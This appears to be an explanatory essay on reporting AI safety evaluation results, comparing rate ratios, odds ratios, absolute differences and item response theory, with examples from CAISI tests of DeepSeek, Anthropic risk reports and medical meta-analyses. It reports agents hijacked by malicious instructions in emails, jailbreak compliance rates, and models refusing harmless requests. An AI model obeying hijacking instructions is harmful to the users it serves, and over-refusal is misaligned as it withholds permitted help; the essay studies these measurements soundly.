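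Outside review can catch such errors, but its value depends on what the reviewers see and may publish. METR (2026) had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 when it reviewed the report in March 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the August risk report to work from, and they describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The veto still matters statistically, because a reader who sees only approved reviews cannot know whether they are typical of all the reviews METR might have written.

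Risk reports state much of their uncertainty in words rather than numbers. In the August report, Anthropic calls severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The overall risk depends on the range of probabilities each phrase covers. If "somewhat likely" covered anything from 60 to 80 per cent, the unmitigated share of the risk would be between 20 and 40 per cent, a twofold difference.

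Anthropic also raised its overall rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the Mythos 5.1 card, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low". Raising the rating anyway was a sensible way to allow for errors the arguments might have missed. But if the rating later returned to "very low", it alone would not show whether the models had become safer or Anthropic had become more confident in its tests.

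## Whether relative or absolute figures should lead

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported that AI agents based on the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a separate test with a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 8 per cent for US models.

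The jailbreak result can be reported as a 12-fold difference in compliance, a 15-fold difference in refusals, a gap of 86 percentage points, or an odds ratio of 180. Medical researchers have argued for decades about which measure should come first. Their evidence suggests that no measure stays constant in every setting, so reports should give the two rates first, then the comparison that suits the decision.

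### The DeepSeek results on different scales

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Opus 4. The "12 times" figure comes from the hijacking test. The jailbreak rates give almost the same ratio (94/8 = 11.75), so the two results are easy to confuse.

The table assumes that every answer either complied or refused, so the odds of compliance are the compliance rate divided by the refusal rate.

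| DeepSeek compared with US models | Counting compliance (94% and 8%) | Counting refusals (6% and 92%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | 11.75 | 0.065, or 15.3 the other way |
| Odds ratio | 180 | 1/180 |
| Difference, in points | 86 | −86 |

Counting refusals instead of compliance changes the size of the rate ratio, so a writer who chooses what to count after seeing the results can report whichever multiple is larger. The same switch only inverts the odds ratio and reverses the sign of the difference in rates.

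The choice of US model also affects the compliance ratio much more than the refusal ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a compliance range of 5 to 12 per cent for the US models. DeepSeek's 94 per cent is about 19 times the lower rate and 8 times the higher one, while the refusal ratio only falls from about 16 to 15. The compliance range is approximate, since the article's figures for DeepSeek don't quite match CAISI's.

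For hijacking, CAISI's announcement gives the multiple, 12, without the two rates. If the multiple compares average rates, the US average can be at most 8.3 per cent, because DeepSeek's cannot exceed 100. Suppose a company's agent reads 10,000 emails containing malicious instructions. A multiple of 12 could mean rates of 0.1 and 1.2 per cent, in which case attackers would hijack the agent 10 times with a US model and 120 times with DeepSeek's. It could also mean rates of 8 and 96 per cent, which would give 800 and 9,600 hijackings. The company might accept the first pair of risks and reject the second.

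### The case for each kind of figure

The best argument for relative figures is that they sometimes carry over to groups with very different baselines. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses a treatment for high blood pressure that cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40 per cent in two groups, from 20 to 12 per cent in the higher-risk group and from 1.5 to 0.9 per cent in the lower-risk group. The absolute drop of 8 percentage points in the first group would not, alone, have been enough to predict the drop of 0.6 points in the second. If a safety measure also reduces risk by the same proportion at different baselines, its relative drop in a difficult test is a reasonable guide to its effect in ordinary use.

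The same example supports using absolute figures to make decisions. Doctors would have to treat about 13 higher-risk patients or 167 lower-risk patients to prevent one stroke. Treatment may be worth the cost and side effects for one group but not the other, and the 40 per cent relative reduction doesn't show this because it is the same for both. An AI developer faces a similar choice when a filter delays every reply or blocks some harmless requests.

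Absolute drops are also easy to combine across groups. If 53 per cent of patients are in the higher-risk group, the overall drop is 0.53 × 8 + 0.47 × 0.6 = 4.5 points, the figure that Colnet and colleagues report. (They print the two shares the wrong way round.) Averaging the numbers needed to treat in the same way gives 85, but the correct figure is 22.

Many epidemiologists use relative measures to judge whether something causes a disease and absolute measures to judge its impact. Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, traces this custom to a single 1959 paper and complains that teachers pass it on without questioning it. The division is a sensible starting point for safety work, since a large ratio can show that a training method affects behaviour even when the behaviour is too rare to matter much. But a ratio is no better than an absolute difference at establishing cause. DeepSeek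 and the US models CAISI compares it with differ in many ways, so neither kind of figure can by itself show what causes the gap between them.

Odds ratios avoid the arbitrary choice that the statistician Mindel Sheps described in 1958 as "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". They also have no ceiling, unlike rate ratios or the success rates of attackers who can try many times. Their main drawback is that people mistake them for rate ratios. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?*, note that doubling the odds raises a rate of 20 per cent to 33 per cent, not 40.

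Xiao and colleagues also object to odds ratios because a rise from 96 to 99.5 per cent, which they consider small, has an odds ratio of 8.29. A safety evaluator may consider the same change large. If the figures are the share of harmful requests a model refuses, harmful answers fall from 4 to 0.5 per cent, an eightfold reduction. When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of its two rates, and in safety evaluation the rare outcome is often the one that matters.

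For very rare events, raw counts with an upper limit are safer than any comparison. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, so a rate ratio with that model as the baseline has no finite value.

CAISI's tables have a similar problem at the other end of the scale. GPT-5.5 scored "100.0 ± 0.0" on a mathematics test with 30 problems. The other models' scores and standard errors are consistent with 210 attempts, seven at each problem. If all the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.4 per cent by the rule of three. If repeated attempts at a problem always had the same result, the limit would be about 10 per cent. Reporting "no failures on 30 problems, seven attempts each" would let readers calculate both limits.

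A count also depends on which attacks are used. In a separate post on agent hijacking, CAISI describes an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor but did far worse against new attacks written for it. The same caution applies to GLM-5.2, which withstood an automated search for new attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed US models.

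### The dispute over odds ratios

A measure is portable if its value stays the same across groups with different baseline rates. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argue in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research* that odds ratios are portable and risk ratios (the medical name for rate ratios) are not. If the odds ratio is fixed, the risk ratio moves towards 1 as the outcome becomes more common. Across 140,620 trials, they found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was.

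They therefore want researchers to estimate an odds ratio, then convert it into a rate for whatever baseline a patient has:

new rate = OR × baseline / (1 + baseline × (OR − 1))

One of their examples is a treatment for prostate cancer with an odds ratio of 0.64 for death and a risk ratio of 0.75. If 10 per cent of untreated patients die, the odds ratio implies treating 30 patients to prevent one death, while the risk ratio implies treating 40. (The paper gives 58 and 80, which fit a baseline of 5 per cent.) So the choice of ratio changes the estimated benefit, even when both ratios come from the same trials.

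Xiao and colleagues replied that Doi's team had mixed trials of unrelated treatments, which could hide a link between odds ratios and baselines. They instead measured the correlation between the two within each of 40,243 meta-analyses, each combining trials of one question. In nearly half, the correlation was stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, and most correlations were negative.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the meta-analyses had only three trials, and with so few, chance alone produces a correlation that strong a third of the time. The negative correlation is also partly an artifact of the calculation. A control group that does badly by chance raises the baseline and, because its odds are the denominator, lowers the odds ratio.

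The criticism of Doi's mathematics is stronger. In *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) call the argument circular because it assumes a constant odds ratio and then shows that the risk ratio varies. One could assume a constant risk ratio and show just as rigorously that the odds ratio varies. After comparing both measures in 20,198 meta-analyses, they conclude that neither is universally portable and recommend reporting how the effect changes with the baseline.

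The two sides also disagree about the odds ratio's non-collapsibility. Suppose an update reduces bad replies from 80 to 60 per cent in hard conversations and from 40 to 20 per cent in an equal number of easier ones. The odds ratio is 0.375 in both groups. Overall, bad replies fall from 60 to 40 per cent and the odds ratio is 0.44, so the effect looks weaker than in either group. The absolute drop is 20 points in both groups and overall.

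Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2022) respond in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* that this is expected behaviour, not a bias. They are right that both odds ratios are correct, since each describes a different comparison. But this makes a single odds ratio inconvenient to report for a benchmark, because it depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Rate ratios also shift with the mix of cases when the effect varies between cases, as with ChatGPT's traffic, but a rate ratio that is the same in every group is also the same overall.

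### Whether absolute drops vary more

Many researchers believe that absolute differences vary more between studies than ratios do. In the largest survey, *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (2022), Zhao, Slate and colleagues reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses using I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences in effect rather than sampling error. I² was higher for the absolute difference than for the ratios in about 40 per cent of the meta-analyses, and lower in 10 to 15 per cent.

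Earlier surveys instead counted how often a statistical test rejected the idea that all studies shared one effect. *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, by Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele, warns that these results may not be comparable between scales. Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) agree that differences in statistical power could explain the pattern.

For example, take two trials with 1,000 people in each group. If a treatment halves the risk in both, from 20 to 10 per cent and from 2 to 1, the absolute drops of 10 points and 1 point differ by 5.4 standard errors, so the test easily detects the difference. If the treatment instead removes 1 point in both, from 20 to 19 per cent and from 2 to 1, the relative drops are 5 and 50 per cent. On the log scale those differ by only 1.6 standard errors, so the test would probably miss a tenfold difference in relative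 effect. Safety tests with few failures have the same weakness, so their ratios may look stable only because a change would have gone undetected.

Zhao and colleagues' use of I² does not fully avoid this objection, because I² also depends on how precisely each study measures its effect. They present their findings as supporting evidence, not proof. The theoretical case is not decisive either. Linbo Wang (2022) argues in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* that it establishes only that certain measures can vary independently of a more interpretable baseline quantity, which does not mean that their values are the same across studies.

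Some effects are more stable on the absolute scale than on the relative one. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* combined 17 trials of cholesterol drugs. For the same reduction in cholesterol, the relative drop in cardiovascular events was 36 per cent where 1 per cent of untreated people had an event each year, and 13 per cent where 3 per cent did. The absolute drops were almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.39 percentage points. Chance variation in the placebo groups is unlikely to explain the smaller relative drop at the higher event rate, because a placebo group whose event rate is high by chance makes a drug's relative benefit look larger.

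### Carrying a result to another baseline

The next table is based on two observed changes in the rate of bad answers, a fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent and a rise from 20 per cent to 40 per cent. It shows the new rate predicted at other baselines when one measure of the change is held constant.

| Change at a 20% baseline | Measure held constant | New rate from a 1% baseline | New rate from an 80% baseline |
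|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to 5% | Rate ratio, 0.25 | 0.25% | 20% |
| Fall to 5% | Odds ratio, 0.21 | 0.21% | 46% |
| Fall to 5% | Difference, −15 points | −14%, impossible | 65% |
| Fall to 5% | Ratio of acceptable answers, 1.19 | −18%, impossible | 76% |
| Rise to 40% | Rate ratio, 2 | 2% | 160%, impossible |
| Rise to 40% | Odds ratio, 2.67 | 2.6% | 91% |
| Rise to 40% | Difference, +20 points | 21% | 100% |
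| Rise to 40% | Ratio of acceptable answers, 0.75 | 26% | 85% |

Only the odds ratio always predicts a rate between 0 and 1. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) cites this as the odds ratio's advantage when baselines vary widely between studies. In *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis*, Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2019) warn that models based on risk ratios need extra constraints to keep rates in that range. But a prediction within the range can still be wrong. For the fall at an 80 per cent baseline, all four predictions are possible rates, and they range from 20 to 76 per cent.

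Knowing how a safety measure works can help in choosing which ratio to use. If a filter catches three-quarters of bad answers regardless of the request, a quarter remain at any baseline, so the ratio of bad-answer rates (the risk ratio) is constant. If an update instead spoils a quarter of the answers that would otherwise have been acceptable, the ratio of acceptable-answer rates (the survival ratio) is constant. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this second pattern with Russian roulette, which kills the same fraction of the players who would otherwise have survived, whatever their other risks. They suggest using the risk ratio for beneficial effects like the filter's and the survival ratio for harmful effects like the update's.

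Results from Anthropic's jailbreak filters allow a rough check of which measure carries over best to a different baseline. The filters cut the success rate of synthetic attack prompts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Human attackers' prompts had a baseline success rate of about 14 per cent. Applying the rate ratio from the synthetic prompts to that baseline predicts a filtered rate of 0.7 per cent, the odds ratio predicts 0.12 per cent, and the absolute difference predicts a rate far below zero. The measured rate was 0.5 per cent, closest to the rate-ratio prediction. This is only one suggestive case, because the human prompts faced an earlier, stricter set of filters.

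### Reporting both, and averaging percentages

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main reporting guideline for randomised trials, asks for both absolute and relative effects for every yes-or-no outcome, without favouring either. It also asks for the number of participants and the result in each group. A related guideline, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, explains that relative effects are generally more stable across baselines but can lead readers to overestimate a benefit when the outcome is rare.

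Researchers seldom follow the advice to report both relative and absolute effects. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found that only 8 to 20 per cent of trials did so. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests that the rate in each group plus either kind of effect may be enough. This seems the better minimum for safety evaluations, because readers can calculate every other measure from the two rates but can't tell the scale of the harm from a relative drop and an interval.

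Calculating a percentage change for each person or prompt and then averaging the results can also make a real effect harder to detect. Vickers (2001), in *The use of percentage change from baseline as an outcome in a controlled trial is statistically inefficient*, simulated trials that measured something like pain before and after treatment. Of the four methods compared, percentage change had the least statistical power and analysis of covariance, which predicts each final score from the baseline score and the treatment, had the most. Researchers who want a percentage can calculate one afterwards from the group averages.

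The same thing can happen when testers run each prompt many times. Suppose one prompt produces 40 bad answers in 50 runs before a safety update and 20 after it, while another goes from 1 to 2. The first change is a 50 per cent fall and the second a 100 per cent rise, so the average is a 25 per cent rise. One extra bad answer on the second prompt has counted for more than 20 fewer on the first, even though total bad answers fell from 41 to 22, or by 46 per cent.

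### Putting models and test questions on one scale

Item response theory offers a way to compare models without choosing a baseline. Psychologists developed it for exams, where it estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. For each model and question, the probability of a safe response is

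P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. When θ equals b, the probability is one half. The simplest version of the theory gives every question the same discrimination. This makes the odds ratio between any two models the same on every question, so this version assumes the portability that Doi and colleagues claim for odds ratios in medicine.

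CAISI uses this simpler version to compare capabilities. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) scores GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek's model at 800, each plus or minus 28. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so the 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of DeepSeek's model on every task. If the two errors are independent, the interval for this odds ratio is about 11 to 18.

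That is hard to see in the benchmark scores. GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent of the tasks in a software repair test and DeepSeek's model solved 74 per cent, an odds ratio of 1.5. On one mathematics test, both scored 96. Pooling tasks of mixed difficulty shrinks an odds ratio, as in the example of hard and easy conversations. The gap may also differ between kinds of task, which a single score cannot show.

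Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that equal discrimination does not fit their safety data. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and a statistical test rejected the equal-discrimination model on all eight, although the model still did better on seven under one criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters. CAISI chose equal discrimination for its simplicity and predictive performance. That may be reasonable for CAISI's capability tests, but the safety results are a reason not to assume one odds ratio for all questions.

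The fuller version can compare models that answered different questions, and it shows which questions are worth asking. A question's information is a²P(1 − P), so one that a model passes 99 per cent of the time provides a twenty-fifth as much as an equally discriminating one it passes half the time. Choosing each question according to a model's earlier answers gave estimates of scores on several benchmarks from about ten questions, with 18 to 34 per cent less error than ten random questions gave. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

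Ability scores from item response theory are much harder to read than rates. Suppose a model fails a question 20 per cent of the time and its ability then rises by one unit. The failure rate falls to 16 per cent if the question's discrimination is 0.3, to 8 per cent if it is 1, and to 1.2 per cent if it is 3. A reader has to convert the gain in ability back into failure rates for particular questions to find out how many bad answers it prevents.

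The scale also has to measure something specific, and "safety" turned out to be too broad. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation in the models' abilities across the benchmarks, while three explained 77 per cent. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though some of their checks supported only two. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones. A model could therefore score higher on a combined safety scale by refusing more requests of both kinds.

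The estimates also depended on statistical assumptions that restrain extreme values, because there were many questions and comparatively few models. When the researchers refitted the theory to other models, the 25 most discriminating questions in AdvBench kept 68 per cent of their estimated discrimination with these assumptions, but only 28 per cent without them.

The researchers had to remove questions on which every model gave the same result, because those questions cannot distinguish between models. If a new model were the first to comply with a harmful request that had been removed, its score on the fitted scale would not change, but its count of harmful answers would rise by one.
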